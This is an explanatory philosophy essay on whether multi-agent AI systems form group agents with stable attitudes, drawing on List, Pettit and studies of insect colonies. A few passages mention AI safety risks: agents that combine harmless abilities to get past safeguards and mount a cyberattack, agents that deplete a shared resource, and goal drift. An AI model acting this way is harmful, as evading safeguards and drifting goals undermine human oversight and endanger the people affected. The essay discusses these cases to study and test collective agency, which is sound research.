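# When a multi-agent AI system counts as a group agent with stable attitudes

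## Agents, joint actions and group agents

A group agent is an organised collective that has goals, represents how things stand, and acts on its goals in light of those representations. The usual candidates are companies, courts, churches, trade unions and states. People commonly say that a company wants a larger market share, a court believes a witness, or a government intends to cut a tax, but philosophers disagree about how literally to take such sentences. "The company wants" may only be shorthand for what some of its managers want, or the company itself may have the goal, in addition to any goals its managers have. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the literal reading for groups with the right sort of organisation. The same question now arises for AI systems in which several agents divide a task among them, where it is no more obvious whether the goals belong to the whole system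 or only to its parts.

### What it takes to be an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List sets three conditions for what he calls an intentional agent. It must have representational states, which depict the world as being a certain way, and motivational states, which specify how the agent wants the world to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings under the guidance of both. The everyday names for these two kinds of state are "belief" and "desire", and philosophers use "attitude" as the general word for beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. In List's example, he goes to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. His action makes sense only given both the belief and the desire.

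Even a simple robot can meet these conditions. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes one whose only job is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a table upright. Its receptors scan the table, and when a bottle falls over, the robot's internal state changes and steers its wheels, grippers and levers until the bottle stands again. The movements vary with the object's size, shape and position, but they all serve the same goal. That is enough for Pettit to call the robot an agent. Its "belief" that the bottle is on its side is whatever internal state tracks the bottle and guides the robot's movements.

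Pettit thinks it implausible to call a sunflower an agent, even though it pursues a goal of sorts by reliably keeping its face to the sun. The plant only has to cope with a changing angle of sunlight, and he holds that an agent must keep up its pursuit across circumstances that vary more than that. He appeals to intuition about how much more and gives no measure, so there will be borderline cases, and some AI systems may well be among them.

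In odd lighting the robot may misjudge whether a glass is standing, and at the table's edge it may knock the glass to the floor. Pettit treats the first mistake as a failure in forming beliefs and the second as a failure in acting on them. He still counts the robot as an agent, because he requires reliability only under normal conditions. Occasional mistakes are therefore a poor argument against the agency of an AI system or a government department.

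The three conditions do not include consciousness, feeling or conscience. List treats moral agency as a further, harder test, and he regards conscious AI as very hypothetical. He also thinks that quite different materials can meet the conditions, whether biological (animals), electronic (robots) or social (organised groups). He even suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of chips.

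Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, explains how one could tell from the outside that something meets the conditions, and most later writers either adopt his answer or argue with it. He distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was built to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, one predicts that a chess computer won't take a knight because it "sees" that it would lose a rook. Dennett recognises that this strategy also works on things like the lectern in his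 lecture room, which one could credit with a desire to stay where it is. He rules the lectern out because the attribution gives no prediction that one didn't already have. He holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably and extensively predictable from the intentional stance. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then succeeds is an objective fact.

List accepts successful prediction as evidence that something satisfies the three conditions, but he thinks it is an agent because it satisfies them, not because it is predictable. In practice, the same systems will usually count as agents on both views. Dennett himself argues that nothing could be predictable in this way over a wide range of situations without a correspondingly rich internal organisation. A simple thermostat has so few links to the world that the same device could regulate the water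 level in a tank, so it is hard to say that its states are about temperature. If it also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its states could no longer be interpreted so freely. The disagreement between Dennett and List matters most for a system that has behaved as predicted in every test so far but whose internal workings are unknown.

### Pedestrians, strikers and companies

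List distinguishes group agents from two other kinds of collective. One is a random collection, such as the pedestrians on a street. Each pedestrian has somewhere to go, but attributing a common goal to all of them would explain nothing.

In a joint action, several agents act together for an end. Workers on strike, for example, coordinate, may share an intention, and together achieve something none of them could achieve alone. Pettit's example is people on a beach who form a chain into the water to reach a drowning child. List nevertheless treats only the individual strikers as agents, and Pettit likewise denies that the rescuers make up a group agent, which would have beliefs and goals of its own.

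A company is such a further agent, on their account. It exists to pursue certain ends across changing circumstances, and it has procedures for working out how to pursue them. People in a company constantly act jointly, and List allows that joint action may help give rise to a group agent, but it isn't sufficient. A company can still be an agent if its directors disagree for years about its direction, as long as its overall behaviour makes sense only as the behaviour of a single agent.

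Pettit lists trade unions among the group agents. The same workers can therefore belong to a group agent, the union, and take part in a joint action, such as a strike it calls. The union and the strike differ in their organisation, so neither counting an AI system's components nor showing that they cooperate well can settle what kind of collective it is.

### What a multi-agent AI system consists of

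The basic component is a large language model, a program trained on a great quantity of text that produces text in reply to text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), notes that such a model has no lasting memory on its own and no way to act on anything outside the conversation. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with other software. They write instructions for it in ordinary language, give it tools for tasks such as running code, searching a database or editing a file, and add a memory, a store outside the model from which the software fetches relevant entries. At each moment the model works from its context, which is text that includes the instructions, recent messages and the results of its tools. The context can hold only a limited amount of text, called the "context window".

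Qi and colleagues write the working cycle out as a series of functions. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $x_t$ and retrieves from its memory $m_t$ whatever bears on it, which gives a context $c_t$. Reasoning over the observation and the context yields an intermediate result $r_t$. A planning function $\mathcal{P}(g, r_t, c_t)$ then takes a goal $g$ and returns one or more steps, from which the agent selects an action $u_t$. A tool carries out the action and returns a result $o_t$. Finally the memory changes:

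$$m_{t+1} = \psi(m_t, h_t), \qquad h_t = (x_t, u_t, o_t).$$

In words, the new memory depends on the old one together with a record of what the agent observed, did and got back.

A reasonable first guess, to be tested against what the agent does when the task becomes difficult, is that memory and context meet List's condition of representation, $g$ meets that of motivation, and the tools meet that of action. Calling an input "the goal" doesn't make it work as one. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay in memory of Dennett, argues that his stance is the best tool available for explaining how language models behave. Even if that is wrong, the question about the whole system stays open, since a whole can be an agent without having agents as parts, as an animal is although its cells are not agents.

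A multi-agent AI system contains several of these agents and a way for them to exchange messages. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, describes two arrangements. In one, a main agent starts "subagents", which each have their own context window and report their results back to it. In the other, which Anthropic labels experimental and leaves off by default, one session leads a team by assigning tasks and combining the results, while its teammates also write to each other directly and work from a shared task list. An agent that plans the work and hands out tasks is an orchestrator. Much of the organisation is plain text in the agents' prompts. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course book, advises that every agent's prompt should define its role and describe its tools. The supervising agent's prompt also contains the rules for distributing tasks and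 the format the others must answer in. Other systems have no central agent, and Qi and colleagues sort the possible designs into centralised, distributed and hybrid. Shared message standards, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), are beginning to let agents and tools from different makers connect.

Each agent in a system has its own context window, so even when all the agents run on the same model, one agent has no access to what another has read unless a message or a shared file passes it on. There may be no single place that holds everything "the system knows". Messages also carry errors. Qi and colleagues describe how a claim that one agent has made up can spread through several rounds of exchange and cause further failures, until its source is hard to find. By then every agent may hold the same false belief, and an observer could easily mistake their agreement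 for the settled view of a group.

### Three agents and a patch

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes Claude agents that share the daily maintenance of a body of code, which includes writing changes and reviewing them, while people set the goals and review the output. Suppose, then, that three language-model agents, A, B and C, look after a program that has a fault in it. Someone has written a patch, a small change meant to repair the fault, and the three have to decide whether to release it. A charter, which stands in the instructions of each, allows the release only on two conditions:

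- *p*: the patch fixes the fault;
- *q*: the patch is safe to deploy.

Both have to hold. A patch can cure the original fault and break something else, in which case *p* is true and *q* false, or it can be perfectly harmless and do nothing. Each agent reads the code, runs its own tests and comes to a judgment on both points. Some procedure then turns the three sets of judgments into one decision. It might be a vote, a discussion or a ruling by one of the three. If the decision is yes, a tool call releases the patch to the users. (The bare structure comes from Pettit, who has three people, also A, B and C, vote on *p*, on *q* and on the two together.)

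If the patch goes out with a note saying "We judge this patch to be safe," the note may be shorthand for the judgments of A, B and C. List describes and rejects a deflationary reading of this kind, on which "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for the intentions of its managers, board members or shareholders. The note may instead express no one's judgment, if one component produced it only because its instructions called for a covering note. Or it may state what the system itself believes, and then it could be true even though C, in its own context, had concluded the opposite. Similarly, working software may be a goal of the system, of A, B and C individually, or only of the people who wrote the charter.

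Under the three conditions, the system believes that the patch is safe only if some state of the system as a whole represents the patch as safe and guides what the system does next, such as whether it stops testing, how it answers a worried user, and whether it releases the patch. Asking this about software goes beyond what Pettit wrote, because he defines group agency as something that human beings exercise when they combine. List's definition has no such restriction, though he observes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have mostly looked at the interplay between the agents and paid less attention to whether the system as a whole becomes an agent.

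Safety researchers have begun to study group agency in AI systems. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond 2026) starts from the worry that several simple AI agents might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals that none of them has. A standard machine learning design shows that this is at least conceivable. One part, the actor, chooses actions that another part, the critic, will rate highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the pair behaves as if it did. If larger systems can do the same, then examining each agent separately and finding nothing wrong would not show what they will pursue together.

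Many agents can cause harm together without forming a group agent. Jørgensen and colleagues also mention AI agents that compete for a common resource and quickly exhaust it. Each agent pursues its own end, as the pedestrians do, and the natural remedy is to change each agent's incentives. They also mention agents that combine individually harmless abilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. This case is harder to classify. It could be joint action for a single occasion, or the work of a group agent that would go on to find another way in if the first were closed. An investigator who observed only that attack could not tell which it was.

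## What makes a group's attitudes stable

A group's attitudes are stable, in the sense that matters for group agency, when two conditions hold. There must be a fact about how those attitudes would have differed in another situation and how the group would then have acted, and that fact must survive changes in the group's membership. Pettit makes such unrealised possibilities central to group agency. He allows that one can ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions even to people who act together only once, while they are doing so, but a group agent must also meet these two conditions. For example, whether the agents behind a single cyberattack make up a group agent depends on what they would have done together if the first way in had failed, and the attack doesn't reveal that.

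### A flower, a rescue and a company

Purposive flexibility is the capacity to pursue a goal by different means as circumstances vary. A sunflower lacks this capacity, which may be why Pettit intuits that it is not an agent. It copes in a sense with infinitely many situations, since the sun's angle varies continuously, but it always does so by turning. Pettit's table robot has purposive flexibility even though it has only one goal, since a distant bottle and a nearby cup require different routes and grips.

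The people on the beach are flexible as individuals, and Pettit sets up their rescue of the child to meet every condition for joint action. Everyone can see that they all recognise the danger. Each of them wants the child saved, but nobody is able or willing to attempt the rescue alone. Forming a human chain into the water stands out as the plan, and if anyone starts it, enough others will join.

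Pettit then asks what this group would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if its members had been hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff edge. He thinks nothing about the group's organisation answers these questions, or even gives a reason to think they have determinate answers. One could only work out what plan, if any, such helpful individuals would likely come up with.

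We can predict that the bathers would have used the raft, but this is a prediction about individuals, and it holds only because the raft is so obviously the thing to use that almost any helpful people would choose it. Suppose instead that the raft is slow and safe, the chain is quick and risky, and the bathers disagree about which to try. Nothing about the group settles whose proposal wins or whether the others have to go along with it. A lifeguard service would have an officer on duty and a rule about rafts to settle such disagreements.

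Like the lifeguard service, a company has procedures that settle how it is to pursue its goals, and in what order. To find out what a chain of bakeries would do if its flour supplier went bankrupt, one can therefore consult facts about the chain itself. Pettit adds two qualifications. First, what the company would do may be indeterminate in certain ways, so there needn't be an exact price at which the bakeries would stop making white bread. Second, there is only a fact about what the company would do in situations its organisation equips it to handle, so there may be no fact about how the chain would respond to an invasion.

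### A plan for making plans

The bathers lack what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans". Their chain into the water is a plan for one episode. A higher-level plan would set out how the group should arrive at such plans in many different episodes. For the bakeries, it might let the purchasing manager choose any supplier up to a certain sum, send larger contracts to the board, and put hospitals ahead of cafés in a shortage. Together, these rules would largely determine what the company would do if a supplier went bankrupt, even though none of them is about bankruptcy.

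Pettit notes that this corresponds broadly to what the philosopher Peter French described in 1979 as a corporation's internal decision structure. French's structure combines an organisation chart of positions and levels of authority with rules for recognising a corporate decision, which amount to company policy. The rules matter because people in a company do many things that the company doesn't do. For example, the purchasing manager acts for the bakery chain when she orders flour under the policy, but not when she orders herself a sandwich.

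Critics of French have objected that real companies don't make decisions the way their charts describe. This is a good reason not to infer a company's attitudes from its official documents. It is a weaker objection to Pettit, who requires the company to have an established way of adjusting to circumstances, but not an official one. An unwritten routine should be enough, provided it would outlast the people who now follow it. The objection also applies to AI systems, where the organisation is largely text in the agents' prompts. If a charter requires two conditions for a release but the agents check only one before going ahead, the charter is poor evidence of what the system would do.

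*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) describes a bootstrapping puzzle about where the higher-level plan comes from. Pettit holds that individuals become a corporate person by undertaking to reason at the collective level. But only an agent seems able to undertake something, so the group would apparently have to be an agent before it could become one.

One reply, suggested by the beach rescue, is that people can act jointly without yet being a group agent, and so can jointly agree on a procedure. The founders of a club need to act together only once, much as the rescuers do, to adopt a procedure that works for later occasions. The puzzle doesn't come up for most multi-agent AI systems, because a developer writes the procedure from outside. It would come up for agents that started with no common procedure and worked one out among themselves.

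### Circumstances and personnel

A procedure that covers many situations still might not give a group attitudes of its own, if what came out of it depended entirely on who was operating it. Pettit therefore requires a group agent to have what decision theorists call a kinematics, a settled basis for updating its attitudes as circumstances change. The textbook example is conditionalisation. An agent that learns $e$ should give a proposition $s$ the probability that it previously gave to $s$ on the supposition that $e$ is true. Suppose a toymaker gives a probability of 0.9 to a new toy's being safe, and that a certain test fails 5% of safe toys and 80% of unsafe ones. If the toy fails, the new probability is

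$$P(s \mid e) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.36.$$

The starting probability and the test's error rates determine this figure before anyone runs the test, regardless of who runs it. Few companies calculate such a figure, but Pettit requires only some disposition to update that holds up under "changes in or of its personnel". The words "in or of" cover both a director who loses interest in the business and one who leaves.

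Pettit uses no symbols for this, but one can write the idea down. Let $c$ stand for the circumstances, meaning the situation the group faces and all the evidence that has reached it so far. Let $m$ stand for the membership, meaning who fills which position. The group's attitudes are then a function $A(c, m)$. Let $R$ be the range of circumstances with which the group's organisation equips it to cope, and $M$ the set of memberships that its rules permit. Robustness to changes of personnel comes to this:

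$$A(c, m) = A(c, m') \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } R \text{ and all } m, m' \text{ in } M.$$

The same circumstances lead to the same attitudes, whoever properly fills the positions. We can therefore leave out $m$ and write the attitudes as $K(c)$, where $K$ is the group's kinematics. As $c$ varies, $K(c)$ must also change when the evidence and the group's goals call for a change, and otherwise stay the same. As with the robot, occasional lapses in either respect don't disqualify the group.

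Read strictly, the equation is hard to satisfy. Suppose a board votes four to three to open shops abroad, then one of the four retires and her successor opposes the plan after looking at the same figures. The majority flips although the circumstances haven't changed. If the kinematics required only that the rule of majority voting survive such a change, stability would be far too easy to achieve. A voting machine that reports the majority among whoever presses its buttons would then have stable beliefs on every subject put to a vote.

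Stability seems to come in degrees and to belong to particular attitudes. The board's belief about foreign shops isn't very stable, but its aim of making a profit may be extremely stable, since nearly anyone who could join the board under its rules would pursue that aim in the job. Groups can also make an unstable attitude more stable. A court that follows precedent holds later judges to rulings that some of them would have voted against, so a view that first won only a bare majority can last for generations.

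A stable attitude can still change in response to evidence. A program that prints "safe" whatever its input has a constant output but expresses no attitude. It satisfies the equation because swapping its parts or its operators never changes the result, but evidence never changes the result either. A long record of identical verdicts is therefore weak evidence of a stable belief. To interpret the record, one has to know whether the verdict should ever have changed.

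Pettit argues that a group can pledge an intention, and so give up in advance the excuse that it changed its mind. The reward for keeping its word can be enough to keep the intention stable. A group can't pledge a belief, because beliefs have to reflect data outside its control. For example, a company can reasonably promise to deliver toys by December, but not to go on believing that they are safe.

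Goals can change too. Pettit allows an agent's goals to be "fixed or fluid", and he counts as agents systems whose procedures pick out which goals to pursue. Suppose a vaccine ends the disease that a charity exists to fight, and the trustees, following the charity's rules, turn it to another illness. The goal has changed in response to a change in $c$, so the charity still qualifies. In a second charity, nobody decides to change the goal, but each new group of volunteers spends a little more of the money on a cause of its own, until little is left for the original one. This charity's goal has changed with $m$. In AI systems, the corresponding worry is goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its original goal.

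### The patch under four changes

Pettit's conditions concern human groups, so applying them to the three agents that have to decide about a patch extends his account. One practical advantage of this extension is that a developer can often save the state of a software system, change one thing and run it again, which nobody can do with a company.

Suppose A, B and C have finished their tests and written the results in a shared log. The system judges from these results that the patch fixes the fault (*p*) and is safe to deploy (*q*), and it is about to release the patch. The developer saves this state and tries four changes, one at a time.

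| Change | What a stable system does | What counts against stability |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence: a further test shows that the patch corrupts saved files | Gives up *q*, holds back the patch and warns users who ask about it | Releases the patch anyway, or calls it unsafe and still releases it |
| Replaced agent: a different model takes over C's role, with C's instructions and access to the log | Keeps its judgments on *p* and *q* | Reverses a judgment although the evidence is the same |
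| Reordered messages: C's report arrives before A's | Keeps its judgments | Sides with whichever agent reports first |
| Deleted memory: C's private notes disappear but the log remains | Recovers the results from the log, or repeats the tests | Reverses a judgment, or takes the missing notes to mean that C found nothing wrong |

The new evidence tests whether the system changes its related attitudes and actions as well as what it says. Pettit describes a group's attitudes and habits of inference as an interconnected web, so a change in one attitude should change others that depend on it. If the system announces that the patch is unsafe and then releases it, the announcement is not connected to what guides the release. The test should also include a control in which something irrelevant changes, such as the name of the patch's author, since the system should not give up *q* for that reason.

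The replacement has to keep to the rules, just as a company's new director has to take on the duties of the post. C's instructions contain the charter, so if the developer removes them along with the model, she removes part of the organisation itself, and we can infer little from a different verdict about how robust that organisation is. The new model also has to differ from the old one. If A, B and C all run on the same model, the system will pass almost automatically when the replacement is another copy of it.

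It is reasonable to vary message order because a report's influence on the other agents might depend on when it arrives. Sometimes it should depend on that. If C's report corrects a mistake in A's, for example, reversing the order changes the evidence. The developer should therefore only reorder reports that make equally good sense in either order.

Deleting a memory can likewise affect either the components or the evidence. If the log survives, the system can recover what it lost and should reach the same judgments, though perhaps more slowly. If the log and every other record of the verdict are also gone, the system should return to having no view about *q* and start testing again. If it immediately answered "safe" instead, that would suggest the tests had little influence on its earlier verdict.

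Passing the test in any single row is not enough to establish stability. The program that always prints "safe" passes the tests that replace an agent, reorder the messages or delete the notes, and fails only the test that adds new evidence. A system that decided by tossing a coin might pass any one of the tests by luck. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same system may give a different verdict when nothing has changed. The developer therefore has to compare how often the system reaches a verdict with and without each change. If the system approves the patch in 18 of 20 unaltered runs and in 17 of 20 with a new C, the replacement has made no visible difference. If it approves in only 6 of 20 with the new C, the judgment seems to have depended heavily on one component. Jørgensen and colleagues base a formal test of collective agency on imposed changes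 of this general kind.

### How wide must the range be?

All of this holds only within $R$, the range of circumstances with which the organisation can cope, and we haven't yet said how large $R$ must be. Pettit leaves this to intuition. If the system's own design set the size of the range, a sunflower would qualify, because it copes very well within the range of angles for which evolution has fitted it. Counting situations won't help either, because even the sunflower's range contains infinitely many angles.

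A more promising measure is how many materially different things the system would do to achieve its goal. A script that waits for two ticks and then releases the patch responds to evidence about *p* and *q*, so it passes a crude version of the patch test, but it has only one way of doing its job. If the testing server is down, the script waits forever. A more flexible system might run the tests somewhere else, ask a person for access, or release the patch to a few users first if its charter allows that. If the patch repairs the fault but breaks something else, the script can only withhold it, while the more flexible system might send it back with an explanation of what went wrong.

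A system built from language models may appear flexible by this measure only because its individual models are. They will try something in almost any situation described to them, but the bathers would also have tried something on the cliff. When the three agents work around a broken server, the group as such may contribute nothing to their flexibility. One way to find out is to replace them with equally capable models that tend to approach problems differently. If the charter, the log and the division of roles lead the new agents to a similar solution, that is evidence that the organisation contributes to it. If each new set of agents responds in its own way, the system is more like the bathers than the company.

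This test shouldn't be too strict, because no human company could pass it in a pure form. Every company relies on its employees' good sense in situations its procedures don't cover, and sensible people with the same brief will often differ. We can still expect the organisation to narrow the range of responses, and its procedures to settle the disagreements that remain.

None of this sets a threshold for being an agent, and there probably isn't a sharp one. A system that can only test, release and send back patches is a borderline case, and people who agree on every fact about it could still disagree over whether to call it an agent. It would be more informative to also describe the situations in which its attitudes are stable. For example, a developer can check the claim that the system keeps to its judgments about patches when its models are replaced, but has no settled response when a tool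 fails.

### Systems that exist for one task

Pettit requires a group agent to be able to revise its attitudes across a range of possible situations, but not to exist long enough to revise any of them. A multi-agent AI system could therefore meet this requirement even if it is short-lived, as many are. For example, the software may shut down a main agent's subagents within a few minutes of starting them.

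Some human groups are short-lived too. A government might appoint a commission to find out why a bridge collapsed, and give it terms of reference, a chair, power to call witnesses, and a rule for replacing anyone who falls ill. If nobody falls ill and the first engineer to give evidence explains the collapse completely, the commission might report and disband within a week, without ever having had to change its mind. It would still be a fair candidate for a group agent, because there are facts about what it would have done if the engineer's explanation had turned out to be wrong. A group of friends who met on the same beach every summer for twenty years, but never settled how to make decisions, would be a worse candidate even though it lasted much longer.

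A system of AI agents that exists for ten minutes can count as a group agent with stable attitudes if its organisation would have handled conflicting reports, failed tools and the loss of an agent. A system that always passes a document from a translator to an editor to a formatter does not count, even if it runs for a year, because it has no other way to proceed when something goes wrong.

When a system handles repeated tasks, it can be unclear whether the same group persists from one task to the next. Suppose a developer keeps the same charter but starts three new agents for every patch. A company usually takes decades to replace all its staff, but this system replaces all its agents with each patch. If the new agents inherit a log of earlier decisions and build on it, one can reasonably speak of a single group whose attitudes survive the turnover. If they inherit only the charter, the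 system's conclusions about one patch can't affect its conclusions about the next, and it would be more accurate to say that the developer has created a separate, short-lived group for each patch, all with the same design.

The agents behind the cyberattack attacked only once, but that doesn't show that they were merely acting jointly. If an investigator can recover their starting state, she can rebuild the situation in a sealed environment, block the route they first used, and watch what they do. A new attempt by another route would be evidence of purposive flexibility somewhere in the system. To find out whether that flexibility belongs to the group, she would also have to replace some of the agents and see whether the new mix of agents still pursued the same end.

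## Ant colonies and the acquiescence of human members

An ant colony seems to be organised for action much as a company is. It finds food at varying distances, moves to a new nest when the old one breaks, and defends itself against enemies, and it keeps doing so as workers die and others replace them. Pettit accepts that a colony acts for its goals as a single agent does. He distinguishes it from a company only because ants contribute by following evolved dispositions, whereas a company's members contribute by acquiescence, which means that they knowingly play the part the company requires and accept that others play theirs.

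### From cells to colonies to companies

Pettit begins with the cells of an animal. No cell is an agent, but the cells interact with one another and their surroundings in ways that let the whole animal perceive things, respond to them and update its attitudes. He calls an agent made up this way an organic agent.

He then argues that an organic agent can have parts that are agents themselves. An ant in a colony is an agent because it pursues its own goals in a small way. But it does so "on a more or less mechanical basis", without individual discretion, much like a cell. Together, the ants' actions enable the colony to survive changes in its nesting sites, food and enemies, at least in normal circumstances. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019) similarly note in *Revising the Superorganism* that colonies of many complex insect species have collective traits more like those of a biological individual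 than those of a group.

Birds that forage in a flock could work the same way. Pettit imagines that each bird has just two automatic dispositions: to move towards any food it detects and to stay within a certain distance of its neighbours. If one bird sees food and veers towards it, its neighbours follow to keep close, then their neighbours do, until the whole flock is heading for food that most of the birds never saw. Couzin (2008) describes a related mechanism in real animal groups, a tendency to move in the same direction as near neighbours. He explains how such close contact can amplify or damp information as it passes through a group.

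Pettit assumes that human beings could not make up an agent in this way. We regard anything we do for a group's purposes as an act we can be held responsible for, not as a reflex we necessarily can't control. Others can blame us for it, and we can justify it or at least excuse it by pleading ignorance or pressure. He concludes that if people do form group agents, and no automatic mechanism makes them do so without their knowledge, they can only do it by going along with what the group requires.

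Human members acquiesce both actively and passively. A driver for a chain of bakeries actively delivers bread along the route her depot assigns, and passively accepts that the purchasing manager picks the flour supplier. She may complain or suggest changes where the rules allow it. She doesn't need to understand the company well, but she has to assume that its procedures are fairly reliable and that her work contributes something to what the company does as a whole. Pettit requires the same of founders and of members who join later.

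Acquiescence therefore separates two ways of composing an agent, rather than agents from non-agents. Pettit's vocabulary is a little loose, because he introduces the organism as "an organic, not a group, agent" but later writes of the group agents "that insects and other animals form". Under either label, his position is that a colony can have goals and act on them although none of its ants acquiesces in anything. By the same reasoning, a finding that an AI system's components do not acquiesce wouldn't show that the system has no goals.

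The two kinds of agent do differ in how they change and fail. A company can change what hundreds of people do tomorrow by sending a memo, because they are already disposed to do what it requires and only need to be told what that is. An ant colony can't be reorganised this way. But a company can also fail because its members understand what it requires and refuse to do it. Pettit adds that members' knowing participation affects how far they share responsibility for what the group does, a question that doesn't arise for ants.

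### Intentional but perhaps not voluntary

According to Pettit, a member's acquiescence has to be intentional but doesn't have to be voluntary. He therefore warns that it is misleading to compare acquiescence to the consent in social contract theory, which grounds a state's authority in an agreement among its citizens. "Intentional" and "voluntary" each have a stronger and a weaker sense.

People do something intentionally in the stronger sense when they knowingly and deliberately bring it about. In the weaker sense, it is enough that they foresee it as a consequence of what they deliberately do. Pettit gives the example of a climber who deliberately goes climbing in dangerous mountains, foreseeing and regretting the risk to her health. She puts her health at risk intentionally only in the weaker sense.

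The weaker sense is enough for membership. A clerk at an insurance company may care only about his wages or pleasing his supervisor. He still acquiesces as long as he foresees that settling claims helps the company operate. Pettit thinks that if the clerk didn't foresee even that, we would hardly regard him as a member of the group.

An act is voluntary in the stronger sense when the person had at least one alternative that was acceptable by comparison, which makes it fair to praise or blame them for the choice. An act is voluntary in the weaker sense when the person does it willingly, and not merely because they lack an acceptable alternative. Pettit illustrates the difference with someone who is forced at gunpoint to torture another person and enjoys it. The torture is voluntary only in the weaker sense, because the torturer is willing but has no acceptable alternative.

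A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation also lacks an acceptable alternative. The worker will probably sign up willingly if the wages and conditions are good, and unwillingly if they are exploitative. Pettit counts the worker as a member in both cases. The exploited worker's participation is involuntary in both senses but still intentional, because the worker knows that the job helps to keep the company going.

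This is a low bar. An army of resentful conscripts can meet it if each conscript knows that marching and standing guard contribute to what the army does. For them, "accepting" the officers' right to give orders can only mean treating the orders as settling what they are to do, for as long as they stay and don't mutiny, and not approving of that right. Acquiescence is therefore not evidence that a group is just or that its members share its aims.

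### How a swarm of honeybees finds a home

Pettit refers his readers to the biologist Thomas Seeley for how bees manage to act as one. Their search for a nest is the best-studied case. In spring a colony reproduces by dividing, and the queen leaves with thousands of bees. As *The neglected bee trees* describes, they first settle nearby in a hanging cluster, typically on a branch, and scouts fly off to look for cavities. The choice then goes as follows:

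1. A scout that has found a possible site returns and performs a waggle dance, a movement on the surface of the cluster that indicates where the site is. The better she finds the site, the more intensely she dances.
2. Bees that follow the dance may fly to the site and inspect it for themselves. If they find it suitable, they come back and dance for it too.
3. Every bee stops dancing after a while, however good the site. A site therefore keeps its support only if new bees go on inspecting it and approving of it.
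4. A scout that meets a bee dancing for a different site may give her a stop signal. A dancer that receives several of these gives up her commitment and becomes available for recruitment again.
5. When enough scouts have committed to the same site, they reach a quorum. The swarm takes off and flies there, hours or days after the search began.

Most of the bees never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. Still, swarms consistently agree on the best site available. Few if any bees could compare all the candidates, and no bee has the job of counting each site's supporters.

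*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* sets out the process as an equation. Let $x_i$ be the share of bees committed to site $i$, and $x_u$ the share committed to none. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_u\,(\gamma_i + \rho_i x_i) - x_i\,\Big(\alpha_i + \sum_{j} \beta_{ji}\,x_j\Big).$$

Support for a site grows as uncommitted bees discover it (at rate $\gamma_i$) and as its supporters recruit others ($\rho_i$). It shrinks as supporters lose interest ($\alpha_i$) and as supporters of other sites stop them ($\beta_{ji}$).

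One can work out from this how a swarm avoids splitting between two equally good sites. The rates are then the same for both, so the subscripts can go. Let $d$ be the lead of one site over the other. Subtracting one site's equation from the other's gives

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = (\rho x_u - \alpha)\,d.$$

Suppose the two camps are equal in size and steady, with a share $x$ each. Setting the first equation to zero and dividing by $x$ gives $\rho x_u - \alpha = \beta x - \gamma x_u / x$. If a few extra bees then join one camp, its lead grows only when $\beta x^2 > \gamma x_u$. Without stop signals, $\beta$ is zero, so any small lead dies away and the swarm may stay on its branch without reaching a quorum for either site. If the stop signals are strong enough, a chance lead grows until one site wins, so the swarm breaks the tie even though no bee follows a rule about ties or needs to notice one.

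### Colonies against single ants

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, whose colonies of 50 to 200 can live in a single nutshell, also choose their homes together. When their nest is damaged, scouts look for another. A scout that finds a suitable one slowly leads a nestmate there (tandem running), and the recruit evaluates the nest independently. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* notes that scouts pause longer before recruiting to a poorer site, so a better site fills up faster. Once a scout finds enough ants already there, she switches to carrying nestmates, which is quicker, and the rest of the colony soon follows.

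In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) tested whether such a colony has consistent preferences. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes the design. Nest A had a dark interior, which ants like, but a large entrance, which is hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The 26 colonies split roughly equally between the two. The researchers then added a decoy, a third nest that was worse than one of the first two, such as one that resembled B but was even brighter inside.

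Such a decoy makes B look good by comparison, and a similar decoy sways honeybees and hummingbirds when they choose between sources of nectar. This is irrational because nothing about A or B has changed. The ant colonies ignored the decoy, just as a stable system should ignore the name of a patch's author.

By itself, the result could mean only that the decoys were too weak to influence any ant. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, partly ruled this out by giving the same kind of choice to whole colonies and to isolated ants. An unattractive decoy made the isolated ants switch their preference between two nests, but the colonies kept theirs. This is good evidence that the preference belongs to the colony. If "the colony prefers this nest" were shorthand for what each ant would prefer by itself, the colony's preference should have switched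 too.

The likely explanation is that an ant in a colony usually knows only one of the nests, so she can't make a misleading comparison, while a lone ant has to visit several. The same difference appears when there are more options. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, report that lone ants mostly pick the better of two nests, but their choices become closer to random when they face four good nests and four poor ones. Colonies do equally well with two nests or eight.

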